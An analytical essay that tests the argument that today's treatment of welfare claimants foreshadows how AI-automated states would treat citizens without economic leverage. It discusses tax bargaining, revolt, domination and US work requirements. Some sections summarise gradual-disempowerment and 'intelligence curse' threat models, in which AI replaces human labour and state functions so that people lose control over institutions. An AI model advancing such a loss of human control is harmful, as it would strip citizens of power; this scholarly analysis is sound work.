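# Welfare claimants as a precedent for citizens without economic leverage under automated states

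## The argument from welfare claimants to everyone else

Most rich countries pay welfare to people of working age who have too little income, no job, or a disability that keeps them from working. These claimants depend on the state for much of their income. The state depends on them much less, since they pay little tax on earnings and many have no job, so they cannot strike. Some writers expect artificial intelligence to put most citizens in the same position. If machines did the work and their owners paid the taxes, a government could manage without its citizens' labour or money, but citizens would depend heavily on government payments. The way states treat claimants now would then be a precedent for how they will treat everyone.

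On this account, claimants lack economic leverage, which is the power to win concessions from a state because one can withhold labour or tax that it needs. A general strike is a familiar example.

### Benefits, conditions and automated states

Eligibility rules vary widely between benefits. A contributory benefit, such as most state pensions, goes to people who earned it through past work or contributions. A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or assets fall below a set level, which can be low. *First They Came for the Poor* (Maréchal 2015), a study of how American welfare offices monitor claimants, gives California's figures for 2011. A family of three could own up to $2,000 in assets, plus a car for each licensed driver. With no income, it received at most $714 a month, when the federal government put the minimum for adequate care at $1,135.

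Many of these payments also depend on behaviour, which is called conditionality. Claimants must attend appointments, apply for jobs or do unpaid work. If they don't, the office may cut or stop their money, which is called a sanction. According to Maréchal, the American welfare reform of 1996 introduced work requirements and time limits, made single mothers name their children's fathers, and refused families extra money for children born while they were on the programme. Sanctions are severe because claimants usually have little else to live on. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every member of a society with no means test or work condition, would in principle remove the grounds for sanctions.

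"Automated state", in the weak sense, means a state where machines do much of the administration: software checks eligibility, compares databases and flags suspicious claims. Many benefit systems already work this way. In the strong sense, machines also generate the state's revenue and replace its soldiers and police. No such state exists, so the prediction about states that don't depend on taxing wages rests on evidence about claimants in states that still do.

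### The six steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Claimants supply little labour or tax that they could withhold.
2. States that automate benefits treat claimants badly.
3. The first fact explains the second.
4. AI may put most citizens in the same position.
5. No other power or protection would make up for the loss.
6. So most citizens can expect similar treatment.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the present, and anyone can check them against tax records, court judgments and official inquiries. Step 3 is a causal claim, which is much harder to establish. Claimants might fare badly because voters think they ought to be working, or because governments buy cheap software without testing it. In either case, claimants' weakness would accompany their bad treatment without causing it, so their treatment would not show how everyone else would be treated if they lost their leverage too.

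Step 5 requires that voting, marching and going to court all fail, or at least fall short. Claimants can do all three, and so could the citizens of a strongly automated state, who would have the advantage of being a majority. The argument also depends on the "may" in step 4, so at best it establishes what citizens should expect if AI does displace most of them.

The parts of this argument come from people with different worries, who make three claims that readers often confuse. The first is that the methods states try out on claimants spread to other people. The second is that future payment schemes will adopt the practices of today's benefit offices. The third is that a lack of leverage will affect other citizens as it has affected claimants. Only the third claim needs all six steps, because surveillance methods could spread even if everybody still had a job, and a new scheme could adopt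 an old agency's practices whatever had caused them.

### "You're next"

The best-known argument that methods spread from welfare claimants to everyone else predates the current debate about AI by ten years. *Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities* (2014), an essay in *The American Prospect* by Virginia Eubanks of the State University of New York, responded to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The disclosures astonished many Americans but not Eubanks, because of a conversation a decade earlier with a young mother on welfare whom she calls Dorothy. They had discussed Electronic Benefit Transfer cards, the payment cards through which American states issue food aid. Dorothy liked the cards, except that social services used them to track her. Her caseworker routinely looked at the record of what she bought. Dorothy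 told Eubanks that poor women were the test subjects for surveillance technology, and that she should pay attention to what happened to them because "you're next."

Privacy International's *What to learn from the experience of surveillance of marginalised groups* lists the lessons Eubanks drew: surveillance is a civil rights issue, technologies carry the biases of their designers, people do resist, and talk of privacy rights is the wrong frame. Economic leverage is not on the list. Dorothy's warning is about where a technique goes after officials have tried it out, and whether it is right doesn't depend on machines taking people's jobs.

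The warning is now more than twenty years old. Snowden's documents showed that the state was collecting data on middle-class Americans too, but this supports the warning less than it appears to, because phone taps and bulk collection of internet traffic did not start in welfare agencies. Security agencies have their own history of surveillance. Maréchal mentions COINTELPRO, under which federal agencies infiltrated and spied on Black communities, civil rights activists and anti-war groups from the 1950s to the early 1970s. The two kinds of surveillance developed in parallel, and one need not have come from the other.

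Maréchal also supplies some evidence against this argument. Americans who receive public money as tax rebates have to document very little, although the sums are much larger and mostly go to the rich. If close checking spread easily from one group of recipients to another, one would expect to see it first in rebates. Eubanks's later book, *Automating Inequality*, fits this evidence better than it fits "You're next". It describes a "digital poorhouse", a set of automated tools that deter poor people from claiming, police their spending and parenting, and punish those who do not comply. Eubanks compares it to a spider's web that registers everyone's movements, but whose strands are denser, and more often switched on, further down the social scale. The Century Foundation's report on the disparate impact of surveillance takes much the same view, that everyone leaves data behind but the heaviest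 intrusion still falls on people who are already disadvantaged.

Good evidence for spread would be a documented case of officials using a particular tool, contract or legal power first on claimants and later, with penalties attached, on employees, patients or ordinary taxpayers. A tool used only on the poor for decades would be evidence against it. But if the methods don't spread because better-placed citizens can refuse them, that would complicate holding all three claims at once. It would count against Dorothy's prediction and in favour of step 3, since it would suggest that leverage does protect the people who have it.

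### What a universal payment would inherit

*The UBI dystopia* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the claim about inheritance. It is a post by the pseudonymous Solenoid_Entity on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many regulars write about AI. (The date follows from the comments, one of which refers to that year's Finnish parliamentary election.) Solenoid_Entity, who lives in Australia, raised two worries for people who count on a UBI to support everyone once AI has taken the jobs.

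Solenoid_Entity's post first argues that no democracy will make the payment universal, or keep it universal. It imagines a populist politician asking in a debate whether the money should go to migrants, convicted terrorists, sex offenders, people who refuse vaccines, people at unpopular protests, draft-dodgers or billionaires. Solenoid_Entity guesses that at least one of these exclusions would win over more than 70% of readers. Every exclusion requires somebody to check identities and investigate fraud, which brings back the administration that a universal payment should have made unnecessary.

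The second worry is that whoever can stop the payment can coerce anyone who needs it to survive. The post gives examples from Australia. A cashless debit card was meant to keep recipients from drawing cash or buying alcohol, tobacco and gambling products. Under rules called "mutual obligations", junior staff at private job agencies could cut off a claimant's money at their own discretion, often in error, and some agencies spent 30 to 40% of their time policing compliance. The Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation to demand repayment of debts that people did not owe. Private information about claimants who had engaged in political activism reached the tabloid press. Solenoid_Entity expects a UBI to grow out of programmes like these as governments widen eligibility, and thinks that even a new payment would reuse their infrastructure and expertise.

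In a reply preserved on the page *All of Solenoid_Entity's Comments + Replies*, the author summarizes the argument by saying that the payment probably cannot be universal, that if people depend on it and can be excluded from it, others can abuse the resulting difference in power, and that present-day examples show that they do. This version is shorter and more modest than the six steps, and it does not explain why the abuse happens. It requires only an official who can cut off one person at a time and a person with no other means of support.

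The post also contains a finding that counts against its title. Solenoid_Entity spent an hour searching for people who had lost benefits simply for being political extremists and found none. The post concludes that the norm against using payments as explicit punishment for political affiliation "appears fairly strong", but adds that attending protests is another matter. An hour is a short search, but the result carries some weight because Solenoid_Entity was looking for abuses in a country chosen for having many of them.

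Readers objected that a payment with conditions is by definition not a UBI, and that abuses in conditional systems are a reason to want an unconditional one. Solenoid_Entity answered that the post was about whatever policy governments will end up calling a UBI. The critics may be right about the definition, but that does not affect the forecast. Britain's Universal Credit, which one reader mentioned, already has conditions despite its name.

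Other objections are stronger. One reader pointed out that countries have tended to introduce universal healthcare all at once, without first widening a scheme for the poor, and that a universal benefit is harder to cut back gradually than a selective one. Another noted that the law would probably treat recipients better if upper-class people expected to receive the payment themselves. Finland's child benefit supports this. Residents with children receive it whatever their income, and the reader who described it had often heard that this is why it stays popular.

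In one exchange, a reader described Social Security, the American old-age pension system, as nearly universal, popular and, as far as they knew, free of abuse. Almost everyone who lives long enough qualifies, there is no point in re-checking a person's age, and there are too many older voters for politicians to risk angering them. Asked about disability payments, the same reader called that system "very bad". The Social Security Administration runs both. If the reader is right about the two programmes, how a new payment treats people will depend heavily on which of the agency's programmes it resembles, and not only on which agency runs it.

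Testing Solenoid_Entity's claim therefore means looking at whether governments have run new payments through existing offices, databases and contractors, and whether exclusions then accumulated. A universal benefit that has kept its simple rules for decades counts against the claim, while a payment that opened to everyone and later acquired job-search conditions would support it.

### The same cause and the same effect

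One comment under *The UBI dystopia* comes closer to the six steps than the post does. The commenter had argued elsewhere that a society with a large class of people "who have no leverage and contribute no value" would be dramatically unstable, and expected those people to fall into serfdom or worse. The commenter saw the Australian cases as a picture of how this might start. Two works from 2025 develop the general theory behind that comment. Both base their arguments on what states and companies need people for, and barely mention benefit offices.

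*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their contributions, without anyone seizing power. The paper gives two reasons why institutions serve human wants. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, which pushes them to keep people reasonably content whether or not anyone intends it. According to the paper, the state relies on people for tax revenue, for security forces whose members can refuse an order, and for writing, interpreting and enforcing laws. AI could replace people in all three. Elections might continue while the decisions that matter passed to systems that voters do not understand. This argument is the case for step 4 and much of the case for step 5.

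Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the position of claimants when they argue that taxing the machines that replace workers, and sharing out the proceeds, would only shift the problem. Citizens living on state payments would no longer fund the state, so they would lose the influence that taxpayers have had over governments. They would also rely on the state's goodwill for their income, which would give it "economic leverage over humans".

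That sentence describes two separate changes. Citizens have nothing left to withhold from the state, and the state gains something it can withhold from them. A woman with savings and no job has little labour to withhold, but no official can stop her income. A claimant also has little labour to withhold, and officials can stop her income. The Australian job agencies could discipline people because they could stop their payments, though Robodebt, which also pursued people who had already left benefits, and the leaks to the press worked by other means. Dependence on a payment may cause most of the harm, and lack of leverage rather little. If so, a payment that nobody could switch off would protect even people who had no leverage. Kulveit and colleagues include redistribution among their proposals, in the form of progressive taxes on AI revenue, though they expect measures that limit AI's influence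 to serve mostly as stopgaps.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors (states, companies and bureaucracies) have an incentive to look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. Labour-replacing AI removes the first reason. Drago and Laine draw a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from outside their citizens' work, usually oil, and in their view have little reason to educate people they do not need to tax. They apply the same reasoning to the reassurance that humans will always do some jobs. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have lost its incentive to fund the schools. They think most people would, at best, rely on "benevolent charity".

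Drago and Laine also offer a test of whether step 4 is coming true. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is taking hold when the accounts of ordinary states look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. The measure is rough, since a government can raise its corporate tax rate while every citizen is still at work, but it can be checked every year.

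Drago and Laine are less pessimistic about step 5 than the six-step argument requires. They think strong democratic institutions can break the curse, and cite Norway, but warn that few countries could copy it. In autocracies, the main protection is the threat of revolt, which they expect surveillance and cheap drones to weaken.

The two halves of the argument also predict different kinds of bad treatment. Drago and Laine expect neglect: unfunded schools and people unable to support themselves. Dorothy, however, complained of too much attention from the state. An indifferent government has no obvious reason to pay someone to read her grocery records, or to hire job agencies to discipline people for whom there are no jobs. A reader of *The UBI dystopia* noted that after full automation, societies would have to either give up the idea that work is sacred or punish people for not doing work that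 nobody needs. So the "similar treatment" in step 6 needs a definite meaning before anyone can test it. Claimants' experience can support a forecast of small payments under close control, but it is much weaker evidence for abandonment.

Testing the causal claim requires comparing cases that differ in leverage but are otherwise roughly similar. Pensioners and the citizens of oil states depend heavily on the state and have little labour or tax to withhold; if governments treat them generously, lack of leverage is not enough to produce bad treatment. If claimants fare better when employers are short of workers than when they are not, that supports step 3. If automated systems make the same mistakes with well-paid taxpayers and correct them just as slowly, the fault probably lies with the automation.

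## What gives citizens power over a state

A group has leverage over a state when it can make the people who run the state worse off for refusing its demands, and when they would avoid that loss by giving in. Its leverage grows with how much the rulers stand to lose and how long the group can hold out. The group has less leverage if the rulers can easily replace its members or force them to comply.

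Of the kinds of power citizens have over a state, writers on AI worry most about the loss of economic leverage, and some treat that leverage as the only kind. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, an opinion essay that draws on *The Intelligence Curse*, Woodhouse points out that a few thousand airport security staff can severely disrupt air travel across the United States by staying at home. Woodhouse expects that once people produce nothing, their interests will no longer matter to the state at all.

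This is too quick, because citizens have other ways to make refusal costly.

| Kind of power | What citizens can do | Must they be economically useful? | Does AI threaten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Refuse to pay, hide income or move it abroad | Yes | Yes, if machines produce the revenue |
| Labour | Strike or quit | Yes | Yes, if machines can do the work |
| Military service | Refuse to enlist or fight | No, but the army must need them | Yes, if autonomous weapons replace soldiers |
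| Cooperation of officials and soldiers | Refuse to carry out an order | No, but they must hold such a post | Yes, if software and drones can carry it out |
| Votes | Remove a government | No | Indirectly, if elected politicians lose control of decisions |
| Disruption | Block roads, occupy buildings | No | Yes, through surveillance and automated policing |
| Legal rights | Take the government to court | No | Only if governments stop obeying courts |
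| Sympathy of others | Win over people who have more power | No, but the others may have to be | Yes, if the others lose their power too |

Tax and labour are the only sources of power that require a person to be useful to the economy. A retired man with a small pension can still vote, sue and block a road in protest. So Woodhouse is wrong that people who produce nothing must be powerless, but the other sources of power are less independent than they appear in the table. A court order against a ministry works because officials carry it out, and an election removes a government because soldiers and civil servants stop obeying the losers. If machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, votes and rights could become much weaker without any change to the constitution.

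Claimants also get much of their power from people who have economic leverage. A woman on disability benefit can't strike, but her brother may be a train driver who can, and her doctor and neighbours vote and pay tax. When such people object to how a benefits office treats her, the government has economic reasons to listen. In a strongly automated state, her brother and her doctor would have no economic leverage to use on her behalf, so citizens would be worse off in this respect than claimants are now.

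### Bargaining over taxes

The theory that links tax to political power comes mostly from European history. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), summarizes Charles Tilly and others' account of the early modern period. Wars became too expensive for kings to fund from land rents, the sale of offices and the profits of minting coins. Kings began to tax their subjects systematically, and the subjects resisted until they got concessions, including a say in government.

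Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why a ruler would bargain with taxpayers instead of simply taking their money. In Levi's account, rulers want as much revenue as they can get, but forcing everyone to pay is expensive. Collection costs much less if people pay more or less willingly, which they will do if they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. Rulers make concessions to secure that willingness.

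Some taxpayers can get more from the state than others can. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) describes a model by Robert Bates and Donald Lien (1985) in which governments have most reason to please the owners of mobile assets. A king can take more grain from a farmer, who can't move his field, but he has to give a merchant a reason not to send his silver abroad. If machines produced most of a country's revenue, this model would predict that the government bargains with their owners, who could build their next data centre somewhere else even though existing ones are hard to move.

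Citizens have more bargaining power when the state depends more on their taxes, as an invented example shows. In one country, a million adults each pay 10,000 a year in tax. Half of them threaten to stop paying for a year unless the ruler meets their demands. If he can't force them to pay, the strike will cost him 5 billion, so he would do better to concede anything up to that sum, or 5,000 for every adult. In a second country, machines supply most of the revenue and each adult pays only 500. The same strike would cost the ruler 250 million, so he would concede at most 250 for every adult.

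Now suppose that the ruler can force a striker to pay in full, at a cost of 1,200 in police, courts and prisons. In the first country, breaking the strike costs 600 million, so he won't concede more than 600 for every adult. In the second, it makes no sense to spend 1,200 to collect 500, and the figure stays at 250. If *s* is the share of adults who strike, *t* the tax each of them pays and *k* the cost of forcing one striker to pay, the most that the ruler will concede for every adult is

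*s* × min(*t*, *k*)

If automated surveillance and enforcement lowered *k* to 50, the result would be 25 in both countries, and people who paid 10,000 each would have no more leverage than people who paid 500. AI could therefore weaken taxpayers without taking anyone's job.

People in the second country who live on state payments cannot even withhold their tax, because a government that sends each of them 9,000 a year can deduct the 500 before it pays them. An owner whose machines yield 10 million in tax, and who can credibly move 60% of them abroad, can threaten a loss of 6 million without organizing anyone. Ordinary taxpayers would need 12,000 people withholding 500 each to threaten the same loss. These figures are limits on what the ruler would concede under pressure, and he may choose to give more, as some oil states do.

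Scholars disagree about how much taxpayers bargained with rulers. Weigel notes that Deborah Boucoyannis stresses the coercion in taxation and doubts that it resembled a contract. Michael Herb objects that taxpayers had bargaining power only in medieval and early modern Europe, where assemblies helped to collect taxes and could negotiate for everyone (reported in Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, *Public Resources and Accountability*, 2024). Few taxpayers today are in that position. Many employees never handle their income tax, because their employer deducts it from their wages. If Herb is right, most workers have less fiscal leverage to lose than the argument about AI assumes, and their power over governments must come mainly from other sources.

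### The threat of revolt

People who pay no tax can still rebel. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) based a theory of democracy on this threat. In its simplest version, a rich elite governs a poor majority that could overthrow it. A revolution would destroy part of the economy, and the poor would divide what was left. They therefore gain from a revolution whenever the elite's share of national income is larger than the share the revolution would destroy. If the elite takes 50%, for example, and a revolution would destroy 40%, the poor could raise their income from 50% of today's national income to 60%. To prevent a revolution, the elite has to give them at least 10% of national income.

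The elite may not be able to prevent a revolt by giving the poor money, because the poor have reason to doubt that the payments will continue. The poor can organize a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a war or a slump, and the elite can take the money back once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more credible concession because it lets them set taxes even in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

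This condition does not require the poor to be useful to anyone. If AI moved income from workers to owners, θ would rise and a revolution would become more attractive. But the simple model assumes that any revolt will succeed. Police drones and automated surveillance could make that assumption false, and an elite that could put down any revolt would have much less reason to extend the vote, or to respect it where people already have it.

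A frightened government might introduce payments during a wave of AI unemployment. If the model is right, whether those payments last would depend less on their size than on whether the recipients could still threaten the government five years later, after the unrest had ended.

### Does paying tax give people a voice?

If taxation gives citizens power, people who pay tax should demand more from their government. Several researchers have tested this in experiments that measured voice, meaning what citizens ask for or complain about. Voice is easier to observe than whether a government concedes.

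Paler ran the earliest of these experiments in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java that receives oil and gas money. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages and paid them for their time. One group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and learned that most of the district's revenue came from central government transfers and natural resources. The other group received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a simulated tax, and the canvasser emphasized how much of the revenue came from taxpayers.

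The tax made a small difference. Among people who paid it, 81% wanted to learn more about district spending, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Paler also gave everyone a postcard to report whether they were satisfied with the district government. About 78% of each group returned it, which required a walk of about ten minutes. Among people who had received no information about spending, the tax group was more critical by six percentage points, measured as critical postcards minus satisfied ones.

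Canvassers told half the participants that only about 30% of the budget went on programmes and services for citizens. In that group, people who had paid no tax were as critical as those who had. The abstract of the published article, Paler (2013), *Keeping the Public Purse*, reports the same pattern. Researchers who reran the analysis on the original data reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT's replication database entry, *Keeping the Public Purse*. The bargaining theory predicts that taxpayers would feel more powerful, but Alvarado and colleagues note that Paler looked for signs of this and found none.

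A real tax is a stronger test than a simulated one of 40 cents, and Weigel studied one in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had ever paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors from door to door in some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. They registered owners, painted a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for the money on the spot. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

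Weigel then counted who attended town hall meetings with officials or submitted a written evaluation of the government. The campaign raised participation by about five percentage points, or 31%, and the effect showed no sign of fading in the eight months, on average, before he measured it. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and time to take part.

Weigel considers three explanations and thinks the evidence fits bargaining best. People who were on the tax register but had not paid were more likely to take part, and they still had a payment to refuse. In most comments at the meetings, people offered future payment in exchange for better services or a more inclusive politics. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" Weigel finds some support for a second explanation,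 that the tax campaign convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought and was now worth asking for things. The third is that paying made people feel entitled to something, but those who paid did not take part more than those who didn't.

This is the best evidence in these experiments for the bargaining theory, though part of it is only a correlation. Some people took part even though they had already paid and had no payment left to withhold. Alvarado and colleagues instead interpret the results as a response to what the campaign signalled about the government's capacity.

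Other researchers think that taxation matters less than the feeling that public money belongs to the public. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues call this feeling ownership in *Owning It* (2020; published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022). In their laboratory games, a "Leader" decided how much to put into a group fund, and a "Citizen" could pay to punish a Leader who gave too little. The researchers told some Citizens that part of the fund was theirs, and found that prompts like this could make people demand as much over oil and aid money as over taxes.

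If that result held outside the laboratory, it would help citizens of an automated state, who might be persuaded that the machines' revenue is theirs. The evidence from surveys is mixed. In *Taxation without representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues describe large experiments in Ghana and Uganda in which roughly half the subjects signed petitions and donated money to scrutinize spending, whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or aid. But Alvarado and colleagues report that in the national survey of Ugandans that accompanied the laboratory games, messages about ownership changed how people felt but did not significantly change behavior across the whole sample. Only people who felt they had little political influence acted differently.

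Alvarado and colleagues ran their own test in February 2024 with 1,950 people in four mining districts of Peru. They told some people that the municipal budget came from local taxes, and others that it came from mining fees. Some also heard why the money belonged to people like them. This message made people feel slightly more ownership of taxes but not of mining fees, even though Peruvian officials have long presented the fees as compensation for local people. Greater ownership of taxes made people more likely to say they would monitor the municipality. It didn't make them more likely to sign a demand for a public meeting with the mayor, or to give up a tenth of their interview payment to send him a postcard. In the group that received no message, only 22% were satisfied with how the municipality used its budget, but just 11% were willing to pay for the postcard.

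The form of the tax may matter too. In Peru, feelings of ownership rose only among people who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (2020) that value-added tax, which shoppers pay as part of the price, may provoke much less pressure on governments than taxes people pay directly. People who live on benefits pay value-added tax whenever they shop, but it may give them little voice.

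These experiments suggest that demanding tax from people can make them speak up, that the effect is modest, and that other things can partly replace the demand. They don't show that a government gave more to the people who spoke up. Alvarado and colleagues review evidence on what governments do, from studies of local government in Latin America. Extra tax revenue led to more public goods, while windfalls increased corruption and patronage and had no effect on public goods. This fits the bargaining theory, but the studies did not test why it happened.

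Kananga also differs from the AI case because the government there began to tax people who had never paid, whereas AI would relieve people of taxes they have paid all their lives. People who have formed parties and grown used to complaining may go on doing so for decades after the tax has gone. None of these experiments removed a tax, so they can't show how long the habit would last.

### Dependence on a kind state

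A state that faced no pressure might still treat its citizens well. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that the citizens had lost their freedom even so. Philip Pettit defines domination as one party having the power to interfere with another as it pleases. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave spends his days as he likes, but only because the master allows it, so he has good reason to keep the master happy.

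In *Varieties of economic dependence*, Cockburn (2021) connects this idea with welfare. He draws on Robert Goodin, who argued that dependence is dangerous when people rely on resources that someone else controls at their discretion. A claimant whose caseworker could stop her money, but never does, is in something like the slave's position. Goodin's remedy is a legal right to the benefit, which takes the decision away from the caseworker.

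Cockburn also objects to the idea that claimants are uniquely dependent, since workers depend on employers and people who live on investments also have unearned income. Carole Pateman, whom he cites, pointed out that many women had to choose between depending on a husband and depending on the welfare state. A choice between forms of dependence is still a real choice, because some of them are mutual. An employer can dismiss a worker but needs somebody to do the work, whereas a benefit office loses nothing when a claimant leaves.

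Some republicans, including Pettit, have defended a UBI on the grounds that it could reduce the power of both officials and employers. Alex Gourevitch objects that workers would still depend on employers for whatever makes work worth doing, and that only control of their workplaces would change this. In a strongly automated state, where few people had employers, the legislature's power would be the more serious problem. A right to a payment removes the caseworker's discretion, as does software that applies the rules without exceptions, but whoever writes the rules can still change them. For republicans, citizens escape domination only if they have some power to check the people who write the rules, whether through votes, courts or anything else in the table that still works.

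Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued against Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, citizens' freedom in an automated state depends on how likely a government that doesn't need them is to mistreat them. If Pettit is right, citizens are worse off as soon as they lose the means to resist, even if their payments rise every year. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of future "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth while their influence over the economy shrinks.

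The complaint about domination therefore depends on fewer of the six steps than the forecast of bad treatment does. It requires that claimants are weak, that AI would make most people weak in the same way, and that no other power makes up for that weakness. It does not require that any state has treated claimants badly, so the existence of a generous oil state would not refute it. It also gives no reason to expect small payments.

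## Whether claimants really lack economic power

American figures support only part of step 1, the claim that claimants supply little labour or tax that they could withhold. Many claimants have jobs, and others move in and out of work. They mostly lack the ability to refuse work, because refusing can mean losing their food or their health insurance.

### Who claims

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. About 20 million of its members are working-age adults who joined through an expansion that began with the 2010 health reform. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, set out a new work requirement for these adults in *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). The rule cites a White House estimate that 49.6% of able-bodied adults on Medicaid did no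 paid work at any time in 2024. So about half worked for pay at some point that year, though not necessarily every month.

Older Medicaid members work less. Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Go National* reports 2023 figures from KFF, a health policy research organization, on members aged 50 to 64 who received no disability benefits. Of these, 37% worked full time and 15% part time. Another 20% cited illness or disability as their reason for not working, and 9% cited caring for someone. The remaining fifth or so had no job and gave neither reason.

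Many people also leave the programme and come back. CMS assumes that 43% of able-bodied adults who meet the work requirement leave Medicaid each year, and that 29% of former members return. If machines did nearly all the work, far fewer people could leave by finding a better job.

Carers do work that somebody else would otherwise have to do, often at public expense. But a woman who looks after her disabled father can't use this against the state, because he would suffer first if she stopped.

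Tax gives claimants little leverage either. Claimants with jobs pay tax on their wages, but a poor household can withhold sales tax only by buying less, which is hard if it already spends little on anything except food and rent.

Even so, CMS thinks claimants' labour has economic value. It values an hour of their work at $24.84, based on the earnings of low-paid full-time workers plus fringe benefits. If as many people start working as CMS assumes, governments would gain about $35 billion a year from extra tax revenue and lower benefit spending. CMS says it assumed the hours of work behind these figures and did not forecast them.

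### Worse than the worst job

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward gave the best-known account of why governments care about claimants' labour. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they argued that governments widen relief to calm unrest, usually when many people are out of work, and tighten it once the unrest ends, to push people into low-paid jobs. They therefore saw the poor both as having disruptive power and as a supply of cheap workers.

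That second half relies on an old principle called "less eligibility", which holds that the lowest-paid worker must live better than anyone on relief. Suppose the worst job in a town pays $300 a week. If relief pays $320, some people will leave the job, and the employer will have to offer more to keep the rest. A government that wants to prevent this can cut relief below $300, or keep it at $320 and make claiming so unpleasant that people prefer the job.

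Piven describes the second method in *Welfare and Work* (1998), an article on the American welfare reform of 1996. For centuries, authorities in Europe branded paupers, put them in the stocks or sent them to workhouses. In Piven's view, they meant these punishments partly as a lesson to everyone who watched. If so, when governments treat claimants harshly, they most want to influence people who have not claimed.

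Piven also cites evidence that benefits affect wages. Elaine McCrate (1996) compared American states and found that young women with a high school education or less earned about 3% less for every $100 less that their state paid in benefits. In the 1980s, the relative wages of low-skilled workers fell by 10 to 25% in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan, where income protection was weak, but held steady in continental European countries with more generous benefits. Neither comparison proves that benefits were the cause, since places with strong unions or rich employers may have both higher wages and higher benefits.

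The clearest evidence that somebody wanted claimants' labour is workfare, under which claimants work in exchange for their benefits. New York City had about 40,000 workfare places in the late 1990s, and claimants cleaned its parks, streets and subways. In Baltimore, nine schools replaced janitors who cost $6 an hour with workfare workers who cost $1.50. The manager of a temporary agency in Salt Lake City told *The New York Times* that without people from welfare it would have had to raise wages by perhaps 5%.

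These claimants did useful work, but it gave them almost no leverage. A regular janitor who wants more money can threaten to leave, but a workfare janitor who leaves loses her benefit, and the school can ask the welfare office for someone else. Piven concludes that unconditional relief raises wages, because employers have to compete with it, while relief that people must work for lowers them. Step 1 is therefore wrong that claimants supply little labour. Many supply a good deal, but the conditions on their benefits make it very hard for them to withhold it.

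If Piven is right that governments treat claimants harshly partly because employers want cheap workers, a government that needed no workers would lose that motive. It would no longer need to make low-paid jobs more attractive than benefits or press people to keep those jobs. The experience of today's claimants would then overstate how closely an automated state would control people.

### Why the conditions might stay

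There are other reasons to impose conditions, and most of them do not depend on a demand for labour.

The first is moral. Fox (1996), in *Liberalism, Democratic Citizenship, and Welfare Reform*, describes American reformers, such as Lawrence Mead, who defended work requirements as an obligation of citizenship. They expected practical benefits, including lower welfare spending, but also thought that people who did not support themselves could not be full members of society. A voter who agrees with Mead can support work requirements even if employers don't need more workers. Fox disagrees with the reformers about basic necessities, which he thinks a democracy owes its citizens whether or not they work. He would allow work conditions only on benefits above that minimum.

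Conditions on benefits also save money, because some people fail to meet them and others never apply. If machines produced great wealth, a government would have less reason to save money this way, but it could still prefer to spend that wealth on something else.

Finally, conditions on benefits give officials power over claimants' behaviour. Kosec and Mo (2026), in *Shrinking Welfare in the United States Will Bring Political and Social Consequences*, expect some state governments to use federal cuts as political cover for stricter rules on work and conduct. They point out that after the 1996 reform, states redirected welfare funds towards partisan priorities and put up administrative barriers to claiming. States did not need a shortage of workers to do either.

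### The American law of 2025

On 4 July 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that extended work requirements to millions more people. The law helps in comparing these motives, because the requirements should look different depending on what Congress wanted them to achieve.

Most adults aged 19 to 64 in the expanded part of Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme. They can also qualify by studying at least half-time or by earning $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. The law exempts several groups, including pregnant women, people too frail to work and parents of children under 14. States must check people when they apply and every six months after that. At each renewal, people must show at least one qualifying month since the last check, but states can require more. If a state can't confirm that someone qualifies,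 they have 30 days to prove it.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, already had a similar rule for some adults up to age 54. Those who did not work or train for 80 hours a month could receive food aid for only three months in any three years. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Effects of Public Law 119-21 on Participation and Benefits* (2025), the new law raises the age limit to 64 and extends the rule to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also ends the exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care.

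One change to SNAP is hard to explain as an attempt to fill jobs, because it extends the work requirement to areas without enough of them. States used to be able to suspend the requirement in such areas. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, they can now do so only in counties where unemployment is above 10%. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work provisions to reduce the number of people on SNAP by about 2.4 million in an average month, including roughly 1 million whom a waiver would have protected under the old law. Cutting off food aid where work is scarce does save money and satisfy voters who think everyone should work.

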